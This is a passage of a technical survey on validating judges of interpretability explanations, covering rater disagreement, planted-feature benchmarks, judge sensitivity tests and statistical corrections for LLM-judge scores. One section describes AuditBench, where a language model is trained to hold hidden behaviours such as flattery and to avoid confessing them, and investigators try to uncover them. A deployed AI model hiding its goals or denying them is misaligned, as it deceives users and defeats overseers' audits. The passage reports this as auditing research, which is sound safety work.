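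Elangovan and colleagues point out that when another expert breaks a tie, the resulting label is one more opinion, and a different expert might have chosen the other answer. Grouping items by how much the experts agreed also doesn't show why they disagreed. If lay raters supply the reference labels, items on which they all make the same mistake will end up in the group with the highest agreement.

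### How to tell ignorance from ambiguity

Slips are the easiest cause of disagreement to detect, because they seldom recur when a rater sees the same item again. Models need this check too, since *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language-model judges rate inconsistently across repeated runs. In the Thai study, the three chosen models graded every answer three more times at temperature zero. Alpha between a model's repeats ranged from 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus. But repetition can't distinguish a misconception from a defensible reading, because both tend to persist.

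A "cannot tell" option can help if its meaning is clear. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" that raters must choose when they find both answers reasonable. Someone who has never seen a halo might also choose "maybe", so a study of specialist features should offer two options: "both answers are defensible" and "I don't know enough to answer". The proof about response sets supports the first, but Guerdan and colleagues did not test either one on human raters. Neither option would identify lay raters who are confident that every pale gap is a halo.

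Researchers can also give raters the missing information and ask them again. If their answers then converge, the lack of that information probably caused the disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran this test in reverse on the three chosen models, but not on the examiners. Alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when they withheld the grading regulation and to 0.47 when they withheld the model answer, so missing information can make even capable raters disagree. A short lesson may not be enough to teach lay raters to judge halos, so disagreement that remains among pathologists is better evidence of ambiguity than disagreement that remains among lay raters.

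Recorded reasons have the most direct support from real experts. On the contested Thai answers, the three models' written justifications all named the section the candidate had left out, and the examiners' comments identified the same omission. The raters had therefore noticed the same fact but disagreed about how much it mattered. A was also strict on all three answers, which makes a slip unlikely.

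Written reasons could also help sort disagreements about tissue. If two pathologists both write that a clear zone surrounds half of the nucleus, but only one counts this as a halo, they disagree about the definition. If one writes "halo" and the other "shrinkage", they disagree about what the patch shows, and a better image or a more experienced colleague might settle it. The Thai evidence covers only a few answers, so it can't establish how reliably written reasons would sort a large set of disagreements.

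### Should researchers keep disagreement or resolve it?

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that raters can disagree because their opinions really differ or because an item has several plausible answers. Annotation projects usually assume that every item has a true label, so they treat disagreement as noise and try to minimise it. Plank argues that this practice affects the data, the models trained on them and their evaluation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues similarly propose scoring judges against each legitimate reading instead of a single average.

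*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (*Position*, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim in its title. People do choose how to define a halo, but no one's opinion affects whether a feature's activation exceeded a given threshold on a given patch.

The case for resolving disagreement is partly practical. An exam candidate needs one grade, and a content filter must either show or block a message. Examining boards raise agreement through training and adjudication, and some medical panels discuss cases until they reach a consensus. Even Guerdan and colleagues, who want to preserve multiple readings, first advise researchers to write instructions that remove the indeterminacy where possible. Keeping every answer also risks treating a lay rater's mistake about a shrinkage gap as a legitimate point of view.

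Whether a rater must be wrong depends on the cause of the disagreement. Researchers lose nothing by correcting slips, and answers from people who can't recognise the concept shouldn't count as alternative readings, but defensible alternatives are worth keeping. When the cause is unknown, publishing each rater's answers is safest, because other researchers can still calculate the majority, whereas publishing only the majority would lose the individual answers.

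For network features, researchers can also test the competing definitions. Suppose a test set has 40 patches with a full ring around the nucleus, 20 with a half ring and 40 with neither. If the feature fires on both kinds of ring, the explanation "clear zone around all or part of the nucleus" has a balanced accuracy of 1, while "clear zone around the whole nucleus" has 0.83. If it fires only on full rings, the two scores are reversed. Researchers can therefore tell from the activations which definition describes the feature better, even if pathologists disagree about whether a half ring counts as a "halo".

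## Can models with planted features serve as an answer key?

Models with planted features can serve as an answer key for some concepts. Researchers who plant a feature know what it responds to, so they don't need a rater to tell them. However, many planted features have no description in words, so they can test methods for finding features but not judges of explanations, which need a written explanation to evaluate.

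### Ways to build in a known answer

The simplest way doesn't involve a network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made up the activations that an SAE would normally receive from a language model. They started with 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For each artificial activation a, a random process chooses which features fire and how strongly, and the activation is their sum:

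a = Σ c_i·d_i + b

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its strength (zero if the feature doesn't fire), and b is a constant offset. About 34 features fire at a time.

Features in a language model are related to one another, so the researchers built relations into the planted features. They arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, just as a "golden retriever" feature would fire only when a "dog" feature does, and features with the same parent never fire together. Random correlations also make some features fire together more often than others, and base firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%. An SAE trained on these activations isn't given the list of true directions, so the researchers can compare the directions it learns with that list.

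Other researchers build whole networks around known programs. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so the code is a known description of what the network computes. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits for comparing methods that search for circuits. ACDC, one such method, found the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing did, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a version of edge attribution patching. Each network has only one circuit, whereas a language model performs many subtasks to predict a single word.

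*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) planted functions with known descriptions and left out the network's internals. The collection has 1,000 functions of numbers, 1,000 of letter strings and 275 of words. A string function might reverse a word and then replace one of its letters. One word function imitates a neuron for road transport, returning a value near 1 for "car" and "bus" and near 0 for "boat". Ordinary code computes nearly all the number and string functions, while Vicuna-13B, an older language model, follows instructions to compute the word functions.

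Images are harder because photographs seldom differ in only one respect. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used an image editor, FLUX.2, to make pairs that do. In synCUB, the editor changes one attribute of a bird, for instance from a solid breast to a spotted one. In synCOCO, it removes one kind of object from a scene. The researchers first found the latents that best matched each attribute in ordinary labelled photographs, then checked how those latents responded to the edits:

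TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in firing among latents matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. If the latents track these attributes, changing a bird from solid to spotted should make "spotted" latents start firing and "solid" latents stop. For one SAE design, larger dictionaries matched the bird attributes better in ordinary photographs but responded worse to the edits. A latent can match an attribute in photographs because it tracks something else that tends to occur with that attribute, and the edited pairs reveal this.

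The most realistic method plants a behaviour in a full-sized language model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training on either chats that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. In an auditing game, an investigator tries to discover a model's hidden behaviour. The investigator in this study was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 10 guesses after each investigation.

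AuditBench's models come with known answers in plain English, but those answers describe each model's overall behaviour. Nobody knows which latents represent flattery in a model trained to flatter, so the models don't provide a correct explanation of any single latent.

### A perfect SAE that scored below imperfect ones

Planted features are already useful for checking how researchers evaluate SAEs. SAEBench relies on indirect measures because nobody knows a language model's true features. Chanin used the synthetic activations to test whether those measures track an SAE's true quality, defined as the average similarity between its latents' directions and the true directions matched to them.

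The audit covered 35 trained SAEs, from five designs at seven levels of sparsity. It also included three deliberately damaged SAEs and an oracle whose latents exactly reproduced 4,096 of the true features. A good measure should rank the oracle at or near the top.

One standard measure, spurious correlation removal (SCR), did not reliably rank SAEs by their true quality. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its usual setting of 10 latents, SCR scored the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off, its rank correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

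Another measure, sparse probing, tracked true quality reasonably well. It trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from a few latents and reports the classifier's accuracy. With 16 latents, its correlation with true quality was 0.49 for single features and above 0.8 for combinations of features. But accuracy saturates on single features, where almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

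The audit had to leave out automated explanation scores because the synthetic features have no descriptions in words. Chanin checked these scores more crudely on an SAE for a real language model. Shuffling the SAE's decoder left the average explanation score at 0.790, because the score depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Replacing the SAE with a random one of equal sparsity lowered the average to 0.694. These results show which kinds of damage the score can detect, but not whether the judge was right about any particular explanation.

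### Giving a judge the right description

To test a judge, researchers need planted features whose correct descriptions they know, such as the functions in FIND. Schwettmann and colleagues scored descriptions with a language-model evaluator. It reads a description and three examples, one from the function described and two from other functions of the same type, and picks the example that fits the description. For a function that maps countries to capitals, the right choice might be "Germany → Berlin" and a wrong one "ruby → red".

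The researchers checked the evaluator by giving it the true descriptions, so a perfect evaluator would always choose correctly. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evaluator | Word categories | Factual relations | String functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned for the task | 98.1% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5% | 88.8% | 68.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 39.0% | 40.0% | 34.5% |

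A judge needs to be tested on the kind of concept it will score. GPT-3.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-4 on word categories, which need only common knowledge, but much worse on string functions, so a test using only everyday words would have missed most of the difference between them.

Schwettmann and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned evaluator with crowdworkers. Given true descriptions, the workers were right 97 to 98% of the time. When the descriptions came from GPT-4 and could be wrong, the workers' scores for each function had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the evaluator's. This comparison covered only the word functions, because judging the others may take expertise or computational tools. For the string functions, the researchers could measure the evaluator's accuracy without human raters, because running the code gives the right answer.

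The fine-tuned evaluator's figures are probably too favourable. Its training data came from true descriptions of the same functions that appear in the test, so the table doesn't show how well it would handle new ones. The word functions are also an imperfect answer key. For the category "proteins", Vicuna returned an average of 0.40 for ten related words, compared with 0.99 for "biology". If a planted function doesn't respond to what its description names, a judge can lose points for reading the description correctly.

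A more general weakness is that vague descriptions can pass. The two wrong examples come from randomly chosen functions, so the description "transport" will usually identify the right word even if the function responds only to road transport. Some functions have exceptions, such as one that gives the capital of every country except those in South America, but only 2 of the 10 test items for such a function involve the exception. GPT-4 almost always missed the exceptions when it described these functions, yet the evaluator scored its descriptions slightly higher than those of functions without exceptions.

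Asking a language model to compare two descriptions directly didn't solve this. GPT-4 treated "road transportation" and "transportation" as descriptions of the same function. Testing a judge on true descriptions is therefore not enough, and a researcher also has to check whether the judge gives wrong descriptions lower scores.

### Changing a correct explanation

Oikarinen and colleagues ran sanity checks that deleted or added concept labels, which tests the formula that turns labels into a score. Testing the judge requires changing the words of the explanation and having the judge assign the labels.

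Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran an experiment of this kind on scientific claims. Seven language models judged whether a claim went beyond its evidence, before and after a small edit. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim broader ("in this basin" becoming "in all basins") or firmer ("may improve" becoming "improves"), so the verdict should have changed. The researchers measured two probabilities:

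S = P(verdict stays the same, given an edit that preserves the meaning)

R = P(verdict changes, given an edit that changes the meaning)

They call R construct sensitivity, but "responsiveness" is a clearer name here because R is not the share of true positives that a judge identifies. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, so S alone can't distinguish a good judge from one that ignores what it reads.

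Each judge graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers set the cut-off for a changed verdict so that S was at least 0.90 for every judge. On average, the judges ignored nearly all the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but missed about two thirds of the real changes in meaning (R = 0.319). The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561.

The judges were worse at detecting firmer claims (0.262) than broader ones (0.383). They responded to stronger quantifiers, such as "all" in place of "some", 44.5% of the time, but to the removal of a hedge such as "may" 21% of the time.

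These results don't transfer directly to feature explanations. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may detect more. Scoring an explanation against examples also gives a judge more evidence than a single sentence. But the experiment covers a gap in most validation studies, which measure a judge's consistency and its agreement with people. A judge could be very consistent and still give "stop" and "stop after don't" the same score.

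Chen and colleagues also found that some edits did not do what was intended. Three people independently judged whether each edit had changed the meaning, and they confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were supposed to change it. Edits that restated a single observation as a lasting property succeeded in only 26 of 45 cases. Some padding that was supposed to leave the meaning unchanged did change it, because the model that wrote it had added phrases such as "as is well known". For a specialist feature, the people checking the edits would need to understand the concept, which brings back the original problem of raters who lack expertise.

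A judge could also match a planted answer key without assessing whether the explanations are correct. If every altered explanation is longer than the correct one, for example, a judge could score well by preferring shorter texts. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features, such as length and punctuation. On four public datasets that compare pairs of texts, the predictors matched 55 to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. On another dataset, whose labels came directly from how each text was generated, they matched 99.6%.

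The test inputs can also leak the answer. In a separate study, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items that one setting of the Delphi software produces. A rule that only checked whether a particular position was marked scored 0.994 without using the explanation, though Chen chose that position after seeing the data. If a feature were planted in such items, the correct answer would be known, but a judge could reach it without understanding the feature.

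### A specialist concept that software can label

Some specialist concepts have exact definitions, so a program can supply both the planted feature and the right answers. For example, a carboxylic acid group is a carbon atom with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to a second oxygen, which carries a hydrogen. If the second oxygen is bonded to another carbon instead, the group is usually an ester. In SMILES, a notation chemists often use to write molecules as lines of text, acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) is CC(=O)O, and its ester methyl acetate is CC(=O)OC. Most people couldn't identify which of the two contains the acid group, but free chemistry software such as RDKit can.

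Suppose a planted feature fires exactly when a molecule contains a carboxylic acid group. The researcher doesn't have to train a network, because the judge is never given one and a program can produce the activations.

The test set has 100 molecules with an acid group, 100 with an ester but no acid, and 100 with nothing similar. In 30 of the acids and 30 of the esters, the group is attached to a benzene ring. The program applies each explanation to all 300 molecules and calculates the balanced accuracy it should receive. The last column shows the score from a judge that can't tell esters from acids.

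| Explanation | Deserved score | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Contains a carboxylic acid" | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "Contains a carboxylic acid or an ester" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Contains a carboxylic acid attached to a benzene ring" | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The second explanation is too broad and the third too narrow. The program gives a precise target score for each explanation, so the researcher learns how far off the judge's scores are as well as whether it ranks the explanations correctly. This judge scores the correct explanation 0.25 too low and can't distinguish it from the one that is too broad. Nobody had to rate a molecule or decide whether an edit had changed the explanation's meaning.

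The same program can measure S and R by editing the molecules. CC(=O)O and CC(O)=O are two spellings of acetic acid, so a judge's answer should not depend on which one it sees. Adding one carbon to make methyl acetate removes the acid group, so the answer should change. Suppose a researcher makes both edits to 100 molecules, each with a single acid group, and tests three judges on them. The results here are invented.

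| Judge | Balanced accuracy, acids and molecules with nothing similar | S, after respelling | R, after turning acids into esters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the characters C(=O)O | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recognises acids and esters but can't tell them apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Knows the difference, with occasional slips | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The only judge that uses the right concept ranks last on the ordinary test in the first column. The edits show that the first judge relies on characters and the second uses the wrong concept.

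A more demanding version would include exceptions, as FIND does. Suppose the feature doesn't fire on the 10 acids that contain chlorine. An explanation that ignores this exception still has a true balanced accuracy of 0.976 on the 300 molecules, and a judge's ordinary mistakes could easily hide the 0.024 difference from a perfect score. The researcher would therefore need many more acids with chlorine than a random sample would contain.

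The design also needs controls. Explanations of different accuracy should have similar lengths, and acids shouldn't have systematically shorter spellings than the other molecules. The judge should do badly when given an explanation shuffled in from another feature. It should also be tested on several chemical properties, including obscure ones, because language models' training data contains a lot about carboxylic acids.

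Some protein concepts would work too. Cells often attach sugars to proteins at a short motif consisting of the amino acid asparagine, then any amino acid except proline, then serine or threonine. A program can find every copy of the motif in a sequence but can't determine whether a cell attaches a sugar there, so the explanation has to name the motif rather than the sugar.

Perinuclear halos have no comparable definition. An image editor could add halos to patches of tissue, but someone would have to check the results. Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to screen their edited images, and it flagged 54% of the bird pairs and 72% of the scene pairs for manual review. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 scene pairs. Judging whether an artificial halo looks like a real one requires training, unlike seeing whether an umbrella has disappeared from a photograph, which most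 people can do.

### Do the results carry over to natural features?

A failure on planted features is more informative than a success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions, which the synthetic activations satisfy by design. A method that fails on them has little chance of working on a language model, where the assumption may be false, but success doesn't rule out failure under less favourable conditions. InterpBench makes a similar argument about its small networks.

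The same reasoning applies to judges. A judge that can't recognise an acid in a clean test probably won't do better with a natural feature that fires on most acids, some esters and a few molecules for no apparent reason. Passing the clean test shows that a judge can use the words correctly, but it may still make mistakes when the activations are untidy.

There is some evidence that the synthetic activations resemble real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced several patterns already seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. The audit's finding about SCR also matched its behaviour on a real model, where scores with 500 latents switched off fell as the SAEs trained longer. If SCR measured quality, this drop would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

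The detailed results depend on how the researcher builds the synthetic model. Chanin repeated part of the audit on three variants, each with five newly trained SAEs. In the first, features varied more in how strongly they fired. In the second, they fired half as often, and in the third, 1.5 times as often. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with true quality at its usual setting.

| Synthetic model | SCR, trained SAEs only | Sparse probing, trained SAEs only | SCR, with damaged SAEs and oracle | Sparse probing, with damaged SAEs and oracle |
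|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| More variable strength | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Firing half as often | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Firing 1.5 times as often | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

SCR's correlation among trained SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who had tried only the variant with more variable strength would have rated SCR and sparse probing equally good.

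The size of the swing is uncertain. With five SAEs, a correlation of 0.90 means that the measure put one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and 1 in 24 random orderings would do at least as well. Each variant also had only one random draw of tasks. Chanin argues that sampling noise in the tasks still can't explain a swing this large. But sparse probing, the better measure in the main audit, ranged just as widely, from 1.00 to 0.00. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between quality and sparsity in that variant. The last two columns are better evidence against SCR, because sparse probing stays clearly positive on every model when the comparison includes SAEs of very different quality.

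Results for hidden behaviours also depend on how researchers plant them. With only ordinary chat, AuditBench's investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, for which success exceeded 80%. The gain largely disappeared for models trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against confessing.

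Tools that examine a model's internals helped only with some of the easier models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For those trained on demonstrations, success stayed at about 34%. Sheshadri and colleagues note earlier evidence that simple interpretability methods can recover some of the documents a model was trained on. Planting a behaviour may therefore leave traces that a natural behaviour would lack, so tests on planted behaviours may overstate how well interpretability tools work.

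Researchers who plant features to test a judge should therefore vary how they plant them. For the chemistry design, they could add noise, weaken the feature's response to some acids, or let it fire on a few esters. If the ranking of judges changed from one version to the next, it would be a poor guide to how the judges perform on natural features.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a judge's accuracy on planted specialist features predicts its accuracy on natural ones. Chemistry would be a good place to start, because the software can label any molecule, including those that activate a natural feature. Researchers could train an SAE on a network that processes molecules and collect explanations of its latents that name computable properties. They could then use the software to calculate each explanation's correct score and check whether the judges that did best on planted features came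 closest to those scores. For tissue, they would need a pathologist to provide the labels.

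## How far does a small set of expert labels go?

With 100 expert labels and 10,000 scores from a judge, researchers can usually estimate the share of explanations experts would accept to within about 7 to 11 percentage points, but they can't tell which individual explanations are right.

Suppose a language model has explained 10,000 features. A judge approves or rejects every explanation, and experts do the same for 100 chosen at random. For each of the 100, the experts could label which inputs in a set contain the concept named in the explanation, and the researchers could compare those labels with the feature's activations to reach a verdict.

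### Correcting the judge's approval rate

The judge approves 40% of the explanations. Measured against the experts, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.80. Its approvals include right explanations that it recognised and wrong ones that it let through. With θ for the share of explanations that are right, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the approval rate p is

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

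Solving for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.29

About 2,860 explanations are therefore right. The judge approves about 2,570 of them, along with 1,430 wrong ones, so more than a third of its approvals are mistakes.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that approves right and wrong explanations equally often. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when J is 0. The formula can also give impossible answers. If this judge had approved only 15% of the explanations, the corrected share would be −7%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common in disease surveys. They also object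 that the formula treats sensitivity and specificity as exact, although both are estimates.

The second objection matters a lot with 100 labels. About 29 of the 100 explanations would be right and 71 wrong, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 for sensitivity and 0.09 for specificity. The table sets one rate at a time to each end of its range.

| Rate changed | Corrected share at the low end | Corrected share at the high end |
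|---|---|---|
| Specificity, 0.71 to 0.89 | 18% | 37% |
| Sensitivity, 0.79 to 1.00 | 34% | 25% |

Specificity matters more here because most of the explanations are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all the sources of uncertainty in one formula, where n is the number of items the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers that the experts accepted and rejected:

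variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The 95% margin is about 11 points, so the share could be between 18% and 39%. The judge's 10,000 scores contribute less than 2% of the variance, so scoring a million explanations would barely narrow the range.

The experts' 100 verdicts alone would give a margin of only 9 points, so in this case the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and the true share must not be too close to 0 or 1. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate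 enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labels differently. Their estimate is the judge's average over all items plus the average difference between expert and judge on the labelled ones. It works for graded scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge's average is 0.70 overall and 0.72 on the labelled items, where the experts' average is 0.58, the estimate is

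0.70 + (0.58 − 0.72) = 0.56

With n labelled items and N items that only the judge has scored, the variance is

variance = Var(judge − expert)/n + Var(judge)/N

When N is large, the second term nearly disappears. The judge then helps if its differences from the experts vary less from item to item than the experts' own scores do. A judge that always scores 0.14 too high would be ideal, because the correction removes a constant error completely.

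Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the judge's 0.25. With 100 expert labels alone, the margin of error is 0.059. Adding a judge whose scores correlate with the experts' at 0.87 reduces it to 0.030, a margin that would take about four times as many labels to reach without the judge. If the judge's scores have no correlation with the experts', adding them increases the margin from 0.059 to 0.077.

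*PPI++* (2023) prevents a bad judge from making the estimate worse by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = expert average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on labelled items)

Setting λ to 1 gives 0.56 again, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge and gives 0.58. The method chooses λ from the data to minimise the variance. The table compares the methods for the judge that approved 40% of the explanations.

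| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 expert labels alone | 8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.9 |
| PPI++ | 6.8 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen uses the expert labels only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use the number of the 100 explanations that the experts accepted.

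Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled items aren't typical. Suppose the experts had labelled a set in which 60% of the explanations were right, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same there as elsewhere. The judge would approve 62% of that set, so prediction-powered inference would subtract only 2 points from the judge's 40% approval rate elsewhere and estimate 38%. Rogan–Gladen would still estimate 29%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, but it requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

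### The most that a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many labels any such method can save. In their setting, a judge evaluates another model's answers. Here, the other model is the one that writes the explanations, and its score is the share that are right. The limit holds under these conditions:

- The experts' verdicts and the judge's are both yes or no.
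- The researcher draws the items for the experts independently and at random from the same population that the judge scores.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the content of each item.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the items, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

The squared correlation ρ² between the two sets of verdicts is then at most 0.5. A judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's scores are at most as informative as 200 expert labels alone, however many items the judge scores.

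For example, suppose 90% of a model's explanations are right, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.67 agrees with the experts on 85% of them. With this judge, 100 expert labels are worth at most 121 labels without it. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving in expert labels, because a judge that approved 95% of these explanations at random would agree with the experts on 86% and save none.

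The judge in the main example does not meet the last condition, since it agrees with the experts on 83% of the explanations and only 29% of the explanations are right. Its ρ² is still only 0.42, so 100 labels are worth at most 171. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 and other models of that period, the gain with yes-or-no scores exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when researchers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Neither seems likely for tissue features, where judging an explanation takes much the same knowledge as writing one.

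### Calibrating several judges

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping all the judges on a panel and using the expert labels to calibrate them, rather than to select the best few. Calibration turns the panel's combined votes into a probability that matches how often such votes are right. Because calibration can reverse a judge's votes, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, and only a judge that is right exactly 50% of the time adds nothing.

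Calibration would correct the overconfidence that Dawid–Skene produced with the lay raters who couldn't tell halos from other pale gaps. It couldn't separate the two, because the raters vote the same way on both.

Li compared the two strategies on four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges, using log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Selection helped before calibration. On JudgeBench, the full panel was right on 74% of pairs and the top five judges on 79%. After calibration, the top five had a log loss 19% to 123% higher than the full panel's, depending on the benchmark. On RewardBench, the top five needed more than 300 labels to match the loss that the full panel reached with 75.

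These gains look too large to accept without further checks. The calibrated panel's log loss on JudgeBench was 0.016. Log loss is an average, and each prediction on the wrong side of 50% adds at least 0.69 to the sum being averaged, so the panel must have been right on nearly 98% of pairs, up from 74%. Rescaling a combined score wouldn't normally add so much accuracy. The correct answer may have been coded the same way in nearly every pair, which calibration could learn without using the judges' scores. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these figures, but it assumes that the judges' reliability is known, and 100 labels would measure it only roughly.

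### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by estimating the judge's error rates and the share of interest together, while restricting each error rate to a range. The ranges can come from outside knowledge, but in the paper's experiments they were intervals derived from the labelled items, each with a 75% probability of containing the true rate.

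On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

Wrong bounds on the judge's error rates introduce an error that more data can't remove. Shen and colleagues show that when the thing being counted is rare, mistakes about the judge's false positive rate distort the estimate most. If 29% of explanations were right, an error in the assumed false positive rate would shift the estimate 2.5 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. A researcher could take bounds from tests on planted features, but only after checking that the judge makes similar errors on natural ones.

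### Which items should experts label?

Choosing items for expert labeling at random is the safest default, but many of the labels then go to items the judge gets right. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) send experts more of the items on which the model is uncertain. Every item must still have some chance of selection, and labeled items that had a low chance must be given more weight in the estimate.

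Suppose the judge is unsure about 1,000 explanations and confident about 9,000. The researcher sends the experts 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. Each label then represents about 17 explanations in the unsure group and 225 in the confident group. One unexpected mistake among the 40 from the confident group therefore moves the overall estimate by more than 2 percentage points.

This is why *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimate noisier. This problem is likely with specialist features, since a judge that mistakes every pale gap for a halo may do so with high confidence. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method that learns from the data how much to rely on noisy uncertainty scores, and tests it on data that includes tissue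 images and proteins.

Rare types of feature need their own quota. If 2% of the features concern tissue, a random sample of 100 would contain two on average, and none 13% of the time. A quota of 50 tissue features would give a margin of error of at most 14 percentage points for that group, even without a judge.

### Why labels from easy features don't carry over

If the judge approved every explanation that experts labelled, researchers can't use the labels to estimate how many good explanations it rejects. Bouchacourt and Brison's medical study also had this limit. The problem can arise when researchers label the features with the highest scores because their explanations are the easiest to check.

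A judge's error rates also change with the subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers that Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave to exam questions with known answers. For one judge, Mistral Large, Youden's J was 0.40 on Gemma's mathematics answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. In biology, it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

Gemma was 5 points more accurate than Qwen in biology. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap at 15 points. A researcher who compares two explanation methods should therefore collect expert labels for each.

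The same mistake could badly distort an estimate for specialist features. Suppose a researcher measures a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on everyday features, then applies them to tissue features, where the true rates are 0.80 and 0.50. If only 10% of the tissue explanations are right, the judge will approve 53%, and the corrected estimate will be 47%. The confidence interval would not reflect this error, because it covers only the chance variation in the labels. Even 30 or 40 expert labels on tissue features would probably expose it.

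### What if the experts are wrong?

All these methods assume that the experts' answers are correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) lists it as a limitation.

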